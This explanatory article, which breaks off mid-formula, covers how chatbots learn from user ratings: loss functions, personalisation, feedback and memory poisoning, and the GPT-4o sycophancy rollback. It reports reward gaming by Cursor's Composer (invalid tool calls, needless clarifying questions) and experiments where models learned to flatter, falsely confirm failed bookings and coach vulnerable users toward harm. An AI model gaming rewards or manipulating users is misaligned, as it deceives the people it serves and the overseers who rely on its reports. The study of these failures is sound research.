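# Learning from user ratings: personalisation and exposure to manipulation by others

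## How a user's rating changes a model

*User feedback* is any reaction from an AI model's users that its developer uses to train it. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its developer first trains it on a vast amount of text, then trains it further so that its answers suit people. For this second stage, developers have relied heavily on paid annotators, who compare answers according to written guidelines. Several now also use ordinary users' reactions, such as a press of the thumbs-up button, a heart emoji, an edit that a programmer keeps, or a complaint in the next message.

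Users vastly outnumber annotators and run into faults that annotators never see. But their tastes differ, and occasionally their intentions are bad. When they share a model, one user's rating can change the answers others receive. Developers therefore have to decide how much a model serving one person should learn from everyone else.

### From the click to the new model

When a user presses thumbs-up under a short, blunt answer, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around it, even if she has opted out of training in general, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, detaches it from her user ID before using it, and does not combine it with her other conversations, according to *Is my data used for model training?* Removing her ID and keeping her conversations separate protects her privacy, but it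 also means that a trainer who looks at the record cannot tell whether she always likes short answers or liked only this one.

Next the developer selects which reactions to learn from. Most answers receive none. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. Awkward design may partly explain why users react so rarely. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Tahaei, 2026), from a project with eBay, reviewed the industry's feedback tools and found them hard to discover and unclearly worded. The Meta team chose the heart because it correlated with retention, meaning that a new user was still active in the second week. If a user's first-day share of hearts was ten percentage points higher, their odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for the same difference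 in thumbs-up.

The team then built a training set of one million messages in which hearts made up 10%, a hundred times their share of live traffic. The few users who react therefore have a large influence on training, and their reactions are unrepresentative. Hearts were most common in companionable chat, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave one as a goodbye. Selection can also involve human readers. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models.

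New answers have no ratings, so the developer uses existing ratings to train a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate a response. Meta's version takes in up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and a response, and estimates the probability that the response would get a heart. During training, the chatbot wrote four candidate answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the trainers adjusted the chatbot towards the highest-scoring one. They repeated this for about 10,000 steps, which took one to two days on 256 processors.

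Han and colleagues combined hearts, weighted at either 0.1 or 0.3, with a reward model for helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and one for safety weighted at 0.3. ChatGPT's training also combines several weighted reward signals, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

Before release, the developer tests the candidate. OpenAI lists automated evaluations, hands-on trials by staff, safety checks and finally an A/B test, in which a small share of users receive the new model and the company compares their thumbs and usage with everyone else's. Meta could partly predict its own A/B results. Across ten earlier versions, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in real hearts. In the live test, the version with a heart weight of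 0.1 drew 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the version with 0.3 drew 28% more. The 28% gain raised the share of messages receiving a heart from 0.1% to 0.128%.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can collect users' reactions, update its model, test it and ship it in about five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

### Preference tuning and its two losses

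*Preference tuning* trains a model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Some methods use a reward model, and others train on the ratings directly. In both cases, the developer usually keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, and penalises the model being trained for drifting from it. Without this penalty, training for high ratings can lead the model to produce ungrammatical text or give the same high-scoring answer every time.

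Training works by lowering a number called the loss. Two losses recur in research on user feedback, and both rest on one quantity:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is a response. The model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, gives that response probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and the reference model gives it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. So $r_\theta$ is zero at the start of training, positive once training has made the response more likely, and negative once it has made the response less likely.

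KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, works with single ratings. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced it, and Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, write it compactly as

$$L_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,f)\sim D}\big[\,1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,[r_\theta(x,y)-z_0]\big)\big]$$

$D$ is the collection of rated responses, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The rating $f$ is $+1$ for thumbs-up and $-1$ for thumbs-down. The logistic function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ (0.1 by default) controls how quickly the loss levels off. The reference point $z_0$ is the model's overall drift from the reference model, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, so a well-rated response gets credit only for gaining more than this drift.

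The full version multiplies thumbs-up examples by a weight $\lambda_D$ and thumbs-down examples by $\lambda_U$, both 1 by default. The rarer reaction gets more weight, as with Meta's hearts. If there is one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times the weight of a thumbs-down.

DPO, or Direct Preference Optimization, needs pairs: two responses to the same prompt, of which a rater preferred one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define its loss as

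$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)]\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $D$ now holds pairs. The formula assumes that the chance of a person preferring one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards, an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model. In DPO $\beta$ governs how far the tuned model may stray from the reference. Each update raises the preferred response and lowers the rejected one, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

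As a toy example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, a terse one to which the reference model gives probability 0.2 and a long one to which it gives 0.8. The user rates the terse answer up (for KTO) or prefers it to the long one (for DPO), and $\beta$ is 0.1. Before training, the KTO loss is 0.5 and the DPO loss is 0.693. Partway through training, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. Now $r_\theta$ is $\log 0.3-\log 0.2=0.405$ for the terse answer and $\log 0.7-\log 0.8=-0.134$ for the long one, and $z_0$ is $0.3\times0.405+0.7\times(-0.134)=0.028$. The KTO loss has fallen to $1-\sigma(0.1\times0.377)=0.491$ and the DPO loss to $-\log\sigma(0.1\times0.539)=0.667$.

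If training raises the terse answer's probability to 0.9, the DPO loss falls further, to 0.530. The KTO loss stays at 0.491 because $z_0$ also rises, to 1.146. In practice, developers estimate $z_0$ from mismatched prompts and responses in the same batch, so KTO mostly discourages broad shifts across prompts and still allows a change on the rated prompt.

Neither formula has a variable for who gave the rating, so a thumbs-up enters as $+1$ whether it comes from a careful expert or a saboteur.

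### Explicit and implicit feedback

Thumbs and hearts are *explicit* feedback, since the user means to grade the answer. Feedback is *implicit* when the developer infers a grade from something the user did for another reason. Cursor's implicit signals include whether the model's edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. In a test of a model tuned on such signals, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

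The wording of a user's follow-up message can itself supply the training signal. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a bare yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. The method computes the probability of each token in the original answer twice, once with the complaint in the context and once without it. Training then lowers the probability of tokens that the complaint makes less likely, here the padding after "yes", and raises the probability of tokens that it makes more likely. If the follow-up only changes the subject, the two sets of probabilities are nearly the same and the model learns almost nothing.

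Such signals are plentiful but hard to interpret. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training on the content of users' complaints helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. One source of error is that a reaction such as copying an answer depends both on whether the user liked the answer and on whether they chose to react at all. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes this problem formally. Someone who reads a good answer and closes the window leaves the same trace as someone who disliked it. Explicit feedback has the same problem. Meta's training set labelled every message without a heart as 0, whatever its reader thought of it.

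### Shared weights and per-user state

How a user's rating affects other people depends on whether the developer uses it to update shared weights or per-user state. *Shared weights are* the model parameters used for everyone, so changing them affects all users. *Per-user state* is what a system stores for one person only, such as saved memories, a user embedding (a list of numbers that summarises the person's tastes) or a small personal adapter (a few extra parameters loaded only for that person).

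Suppose all the ratings from the user who likes terse answers are used to train the shared weights. She gains little, because she gave only a handful of the millions of ratings, and other users get slightly shorter answers. If many raters share her taste, the shift is large and some users are worse off. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) imagines that 60% of raters prefer directness and 40% prefer nuanced caveats. A model that learns from the average favours directness, so the 40% get answers they like less.

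The lesson may instead go into her per-user state. ChatGPT can save a note that she prefers short answers. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process, which ChatGPT has also had since 2025, that extracts preferences from past chats and applies them in later ones. The answers she receives get shorter, and nobody else's change. But if she corrects a factual error and the correction stays in her memory, everyone else continues to receive the error.

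Kleine Buening and colleagues tuned a small model on a simulated user who wanted concise, casual, beginner-friendly answers. A second model, used as a judge, chose the tuned version's answers over the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. This training is a success if the tuned model is that user's private copy, but the same training in a model shared by everyone would impose the user's style on people who want detail.

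In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026), an adapter trained on a user's own history raised movie-tagging accuracy by 12.7 percentage points, from 36.1% to 48.8%, while one trained on another user's history raised it by only 1.2. But movie tagging was the only one of seven tasks with a large gain, and even there the gains were only 3.0 and 1.0 points when every user counted equally. Some tastes are clearly individual, but for many tasks a private adapter adds little. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) therefore treats the choice as what to share across users and what to adapt separately for each one.

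Information can pass between the two stores. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on.

### Third parties and the trade-off

A *third party* is someone other than the developer and the current user who influences what that user receives. Many third parties mean no harm, but honest raters reward what pleases them, which may be bad for accuracy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because of its sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the problem, and there was no malicious rater to ban.

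*Feedback poisoning* is giving ratings in order to make a model learn something its developer and other users do not want. A malicious rater chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the response. Even so, Hillel and colleagues showed in simulation that one ordinary user could plant false facts. Learning from follow-up messages is no safer by default, because the method Kleine Buening and colleagues use cannot by itself tell benign signals from adversarial ones, as they acknowledge.

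An outsider may also bias a user's answers without rating anything, through *memory poisoning*, which means planting content in that user's per-user state to influence later answers. ChatGPT's memory can draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, and other people write much of the email a user receives. The attack affects only that user, but averaging over many raters does not protect her, because the planted text never enters the pool of ratings.

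The trade-off behind all of this is that the more a model learns from other people's ratings, the more evidence it has and the more influence strangers have over it. A simple model makes it exact. Let an assistant estimate how much a user likes short answers by mixing two averages:

$$\text{estimate}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{her average}+\alpha\times\text{everyone else's average}$$

The *collaboration level* $\alpha$ is the weight, from 0 to 1, that a personal model gives to other people's data, with the remaining $1-\alpha$ going to its own user's data. Suppose the user has given $n$ independent ratings with standard deviation $s$, and there are so many ratings from other people that their average has almost no random error. The random error in the model's estimate for the user is then about $(1-\alpha)s/\sqrt{n}$. If other people shift their average by $\delta$, the estimate shifts by $\alpha\delta$.

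With four ratings of her own and $\alpha=0$, the error is $s/2$ and strangers have no influence. At $\alpha=0.5$, the error halves to $s/4$, but half of any shift among strangers reaches her. At $\alpha=1$, chance error almost disappears and she gets whatever the others like, roughly as she would from a model with only shared weights. The arithmetic is the same whether $\delta$ comes from an honest difference in taste or from an attack. The trade-off changes as she keeps using the assistant. After 100 ratings, her own data alone reduce the error to $s/10$, so she has much less to gain from strangers' ratings. Setting $\alpha$ to zero still leaves her open to memory poisoning, because planted content counts as her own data.

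## What learning from users repairs

A developer can test a model without users by having a second model play the user or by running benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. The case for training on users' reactions is that people expose faults these tests miss and the data match what people actually ask the model to do.

### Faults that simulated tests miss

Simulated users are too easy to serve. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline bookings and shop orders. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. On a 0-100 index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people scored 92.7 against other people. The simulators gave the agent all the details at the start and showed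 little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they changed course without complaint, whereas people pushed back. The agent therefore succeeded more often with simulators than with people. The simulators also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 overstated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale.

Simulators' errors are larger for some groups of users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran τ-bench's shopping tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulators were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Replacing one simulator with another changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

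Real coding requests are also vaguer than benchmark tasks and need more work. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), scores on public coding benchmarks are often only loosely related to usefulness. The company built its own test, CursorBench, from its engineers' coding sessions. The median task description in CursorBench has 390 characters, against 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks the company examined, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code, against 7 to 10.

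Developers can get part of the benefit of real users by seeing what they ask, without training on anyone's ratings. OpenAI takes recent chats, replaces the old model's last answer with one from a candidate model, and searches the results for new kinds of failure. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tested this method on four GPT-5-series releases and found that it forecast misbehaviour after release better than baselines that used deliberately difficult conversations.

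### Early evidence from BlenderBot

In 2022 Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of retraining it on the conversations that followed. Paid crowdworkers judged 85.3% of the original model's responses good, and 94.4% of its responses after three rounds of retraining. On the live site, the share of responses that users gave a thumbs-up rose from 2.12% to 3.47%.

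Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings explain only part of the improvement. The conversations themselves were also valuable training material once someone had labelled them well. Xu and colleagues had 94,428 ratings from users and 22,928 labels from crowdworkers. A reward model trained only on the users' ratings judged 80.7% of test messages correctly. One trained on the crowdworkers' labels reached 88.8% with a quarter as much data, and combining the two, after removing unreliable raters, gave 89.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the crowdworkers' labels, because crowdworkers also labelled the test messages. But when the team trained a smaller chatbot directly on the users' ratings, without a reward model to extend them to unrated messages, it found no significant gain.

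### Learning from programmers

Programming suits this kind of training because users have to live with the result. Cursor began with Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of its reward. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion has an expected reward of

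$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model does best by staying silent whenever $p$ is below 25%. The retrained Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79\times1.28$ is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before. The training had mostly removed suggestions they did not want.

A correction can teach more than an acceptance, because it contains the right answer. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, trained a code-completion model on the corrections of developers at Tencent Cloud. Their system waited until the programmer had finished with a passage, then took the resulting code and used another model to trim it to the length of one suggestion. It then trained the completion model to produce that code from the original context. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Users outside the company benefited too,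 and performance was still improving as the team added data.

In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor applies live training to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. They call the method real-time reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning means letting a model act, scoring the results and making high-scoring actions more likely.

In each cycle, Cursor's software records how users respond to the current version of the model in their editors. The company gathers billions of tokens of these interactions, converts the responses into rewards and uses them to adjust all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites, including CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

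Because the cycle takes only about five hours, almost all the feedback concerns the version of the model being trained. Older feedback would concern behaviour that may already have changed, and training on it could strengthen a useful habit past the point where it helps.

The 2.28% rise in kept edits and the 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-ups came from an A/B test of Composer 1.5, which also found a 10.3% fall in latency, the time users waited for a response. These gains are modest, and the first two measure much the same reactions that the training rewarded. Faster responses may also please people, so the figures do not separate the effect of better code from that of shorter waits. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error.

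### How Composer cheated its reward

Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, which is an instruction to do something such as read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those failures were left out of training. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the chance of success is 20%. A genuine attempt has an expected reward of $0.2-0.8=-0.6$, while an invalid call yields zero. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

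Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and code it never wrote could not lower its score. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function did not penalise asking too many, and without a correction the model would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate.

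Tab's reward had also set inaction at zero, which worked as intended because Tab makes suggestions that programmers haven't asked for. An unwanted suggestion interrupts them, so making no suggestion is often best. But a programmer who has asked Composer for an edit usually needs one.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but people trying to finish their work are less forgiving, so each attempted cheat serves as a bug report that helps the developer improve the training system.

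This argument comes with the stated condition that the reward must capture what users want. In both examples it did not. Broken calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding those cases. Staff noticed the needless questions because they were monitoring the editing rate, which the reward did nothing to maintain. Real use supplied the evidence of cheating, but engineers still had to look for it. Flattery would be harder to catch this way, because users who enjoy it have no reason to complain.

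### One piece of feedback per task

Cursor can pool reactions from a huge number of users. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, November 2026) examines how much a small assistant can learn when its user assesses each piece of work only once. The study's main assistant used Gemma4-E4B-IT, a small model that people can run on their own machines. It did 1,800 research tasks, such as checking a paper's claims against its code, and 2,000 office tasks in a separate run. After each task, a larger model playing the user gave a score from 0 to 1 and a written comment.

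A low score indicates that an attempt was poor but doesn't provide a better one. The team's method, Self-Rewarded Exploration, therefore has the assistant repeat each task seven times in private copies of the workspace. A frozen copy of the original model turns the task, the first attempt and the user's feedback into a checklist, then grades the seven new attempts against it. Training favours the attempts that score above the group's average.

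On 200 research tasks held back for testing, the new method raised the assistant's score from 21.3 to 41.2 out of 100, while ordinary reinforcement learning from the user's scores raised it to 37.0. On office tasks, the new method raised the score from 40.2 to 46.8, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 44.5. On average, the assistant kept its general abilities, such as mathematics and instruction-following.

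The research score reached 37.4 even when the checklist drew only on the task description, without user feedback. Practice with self-grading therefore accounted for about 16 of the 20 points gained, and the user's feedback added about 4.

A flaw in the simulated user also lends some indirect support to Cursor's argument. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the assistant increasingly saved plain text with a Word file extension, which still earned partial credit because the simulated user judged only the text. A person who tried to open the file would probably have noticed. Tan and colleagues stopped this with an automatic check that scores invalid files zero.

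The next experiment tested the effect of bad advice by replacing the user's comment with a confident but wrong one on a random 20%, 50% or 80% of tasks. The numerical scores stayed accurate. These runs were short, at 320 tasks. With 80% of comments misleading, the assistant reached 29.0, compared with 28.2 for training without user feedback and 29.1 for training with scores but no comments. The bad comments did little harm, largely because the assistant could learn without good comments.

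The model that wrote the checklist could also check the comments against the original task and the source files. It therefore left out both demands in one misleading comment, which called for a written report instead of the required data file and an invented figure of 12.5% instead of the paper's 7.8%.

### Whether ratings make a model immune

Training on users' reactions can reduce ordinary errors, and with careful monitoring it can help engineers find reward cheating. These are much weaker claims than saying that such training makes a model immune to people who try to provoke or mislead it.

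Xu and colleagues tested part of this claim on a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot. They sorted users' conversations into four levels of hostility and measured how often the model's replies were safe. One version learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels that a reward model assigned to past replies. Another also learned from targeted safety examples. These paired a hostile conversation with a polite change of subject and discouraged the same reply in harmless conversations.

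| Training | Replies the reward model rated good | Safe replies, harmless conversations | Safe replies, most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.3% | 98.2% | 64.2% |
| With thumbs labels | 90.4% | 97.8% | 59.8% |
| With thumbs labels and targeted safety examples | 90.4% | 100% | 99.6% |

Training on the thumbs labels made the chatbot more pleasant to talk to but no safer, even though the reward model was trained partly on safety data. Xu and colleagues suggest that safety was only one of many qualities the reward model had learned to score, and that some of the replies labelled thumbs-up may have been unsafe. The targeted examples worked very well, at least against recognised kinds of abuse. The same classifier picked out unsafe messages for training and graded the final replies, so the test could not detect abuse that the classifier did not recognise.

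Retraining that classifier on labelled conversations from the website improved its performance there but did not make it generally resistant to new tricks. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe messages caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 51.4 to 98.4 on conversations from the site. This rise overstates the improvement, because the old classifier had already been filtering the site and the remaining unsafe messages were ones it had missed. The score changed by less than half a point on three public datasets and fell from 86.2 to 78.7 on a fourth, made up of messages that crowdworkers had written to defeat a classifier.

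Users' reports were also an unreliable guide to safety. Crowdworkers judged that 45.8% of the messages users had flagged as inappropriate were good. Reports also leave out faults that users do not notice. When OpenAI had AI judges review real conversations, the judges found some faults that users had described and others that appeared to be imperceptible to people.

BlenderBot is far weaker than current chatbots, so its safety rates are weak evidence about theirs. But the experiment shows that better ratings don't always come with better resistance to abuse, and that developers may need to train for resistance separately.

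### Random errors and chosen falsehoods

A large pool of ratings protects against random mistakes. Suppose 80% of users like an answer, but each user has a 10% chance of pressing the wrong button. The expected share of thumbs-up is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.1=0.74$, still a clear majority. If each rating has a chance $\varepsilon$ of flipping, the expected gap between thumbs-up and thumbs-down shrinks by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the majority view stays the same on average, and more ratings make it easier to detect.

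An attacker can choose where the errors fall. A developer might have a million ratings, of which only ten concern a false answer to an obscure question, all of them thumbs-down. Flipping 10% of all ratings at random would create 100,000 errors, but the chance of reversing the majority on this question would be about one in 7,000. Eleven dishonest thumbs-up would certainly reverse it, and they would make up about 0.001% of the data. Collecting another million ratings on other subjects would not prevent this.

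The method of Tan and colleagues has a similar limit. Their analysis splits the model's own grade for attempt $k$ into three parts, $g_k=q_k+b+e_k$, where $q_k$ is the true quality, $b$ is an error common to all attempts at the task and $e_k$ is an error specific to that attempt. Training uses each grade's distance from the group average:

$$g_k-\bar g=(q_k-\bar q)+(e_k-\bar e)$$

The common error $b$ cancels. If bad feedback makes the grader 0.2 too harsh on everything, attempts worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep their order and spacing. But if it makes the grader subtract 0.5 from the best attempt and add 0.5 to the worst, the grades become 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and training favours the worst attempt.

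One of the team's cases comes close to this. The task defined first place as the highest average, but the assistant received a misleading comment that the lowest should come first. One criterion in the checklist then used the inverted ranking, although the others stayed correct. Tan and colleagues therefore say that reading the original task limits the spread of errors but does not guarantee "universal immunity".

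Their test with 80% bad comments was also easier to withstand than a deliberate attack would be. The bad comments were wrong on purpose, but they were placed on tasks at random, each contained a different error, and the scores remained accurate. An attacker could repeat the same false claim about one subject and falsify the scores too.

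## How honest ratings can teach bad behaviour

Ratings can make a model worse even when nobody is trying to sabotage it. People may give an answer a thumbs-up because it flatters them or hides a failure, and training on those ratings then makes such answers more common. Developers need to know what this ordinary damage looks like to distinguish it from an attack.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

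On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

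The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In a toy example, the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.08 to the flattering answer's score. With any one change, the candid answer still leads by 0.12. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.04 and training favours it. Testing the changes separately would miss this reversal.

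OpenAI gave no figures for its own signals, so nobody outside the company can tell how much thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the shift towards sycophancy. The company thought the ratings had probably amplified it, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It was less sure about memory, which had made sycophancy worse in some cases but, as far as it could tell, not in general.

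The update passed its tests partly because none of the evaluations OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. The A/B test also went well, but it mostly measured whether users liked the model, and training had just rewarded the model for being liked. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had reacted well, later called this the wrong decision, and now treats such problems as reasons to block a launch.

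In a shorter statement a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how an answer feels when the user reads it, but advice to quit a job may feel very different a month later.

### What real ratings reward

People prefer agreement less consistently than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between answers. They used a language model to grade how much each answer validated the user, then measured how often people preferred the more validating answer and how often they preferred the less validating one, as shares of all comparisons. The more validating answer led by 10.6 percentage points among crowdworkers playing the part of users, 8.6 on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors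 vote between models, and only 1.5 among annotators recruited in five countries for research on differences in values. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

But the averages hide some large gaps. When users made invalid claims about morality or their dealings with other people, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points, while the recruited annotators disfavoured it by 2.3 points. Arena's voters are probably more like people who press thumbs-up in a chatbot, since they ask their own questions and choose the answers they personally like. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these choices, so they measured the incentive to flatter but not its effect on a model's behaviour.

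Real users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, also reward harmful answers to some extent. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to search more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story or scripting every message to a romantic partner. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

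Some of these users had apparently come to believe something false, and they too gave more thumbs-up than average. Users who had acted on Claude's words in ways that did not fit their own values gave ratings well below average, often because they already regretted what they had done. A person can honestly approve of a conversation that has misled her, and her rating will reflect the harm only if she notices it before she rates the conversation.

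Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. Anthropic's reward model, which it had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, gave different results from the raw user ratings. When the team used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into bad behaviour, the rate of harmful answers changed little. Broader criteria seem to remove most of the incentive for such behaviour, at least on these prompts, without creating an incentive against it.

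Meta's experiment with heart reactions went further by training a chatbot on them. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The share of the chatbot's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2% when hearts had the lower weight in training and to 2.8% when they had the higher one, where it sometimes tried to end conversations that the user had not finished. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Its average helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher.

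Training on hearts also led Meta's reward model to score proper refusals lower, because few people put a heart on a refusal. The team had little success filtering such examples out of the data and relied on the separate safety reward instead.

### Learning to manipulate simulated users

A needless goodbye is a mild case of a model exploiting its raters. *Feedback gaming* is a model's learned use of manipulation or deception to obtain good ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, showed how far it could go with simulated users. They built four environments:

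| Environment | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user struggles with a problem such as drinking, gambling or theft | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | A user wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails | To claim success, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
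| Political questions | A user asks about a political issue and reveals a view | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations. The model being trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already received safety training. Another copy of it played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10, except in action advice, where GPT-4o-mini did both more realistically.

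Real users rate only a few answers, so the team kept 20 of every 160 conversations, treating the ten with the highest scores as thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down. It trained the model on these conversations with KTO, the method for single ratings, and used the updated model for the next round of conversations.

This selection lets rare answers strongly influence training. If a model encourages a gambler in only one conversation in 200, the chance of at least one such answer among 160 is $1-0.995^{160}$, or about 55%. If the simulated gamblers like that answer best, it enters the top ten, and training makes it more common in the next round.

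Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had behaved well in most of the settings. In one conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling habit was considering taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model called this "more like a temporary loan" and suggested how to avoid detection. Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training.

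In the booking failures, the simulated customer could not see that the tool had returned an error, so a false confirmation looked like good service. Careful people, not only foolish or self-destructive ones, make the same mistake when a model does work they cannot check.

### When few users are vulnerable

In the first experiments every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into a vulnerable group, who rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful habits, and a larger group, who preferred sound advice. A short profile described each vulnerable user as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and each of the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else sound advice.

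Reducing the share of vulnerable users to 2% barely changed how badly the model treated them. In an online summary of *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the team suggests that the number of examples matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris without 5% of its training data being about Paris. If so, the rarity of such users gives a large service little protection. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 0.1% of them would be 500,000 people.

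What matters is whether the model can tell users apart. Let $q$ be the probability that a user is vulnerable, given everything the model can see. Suppose a harmful answer raises the expected rating by $a$ if she is vulnerable and lowers it by $b$ if she is not. The expected change is

$$qa-(1-q)b$$

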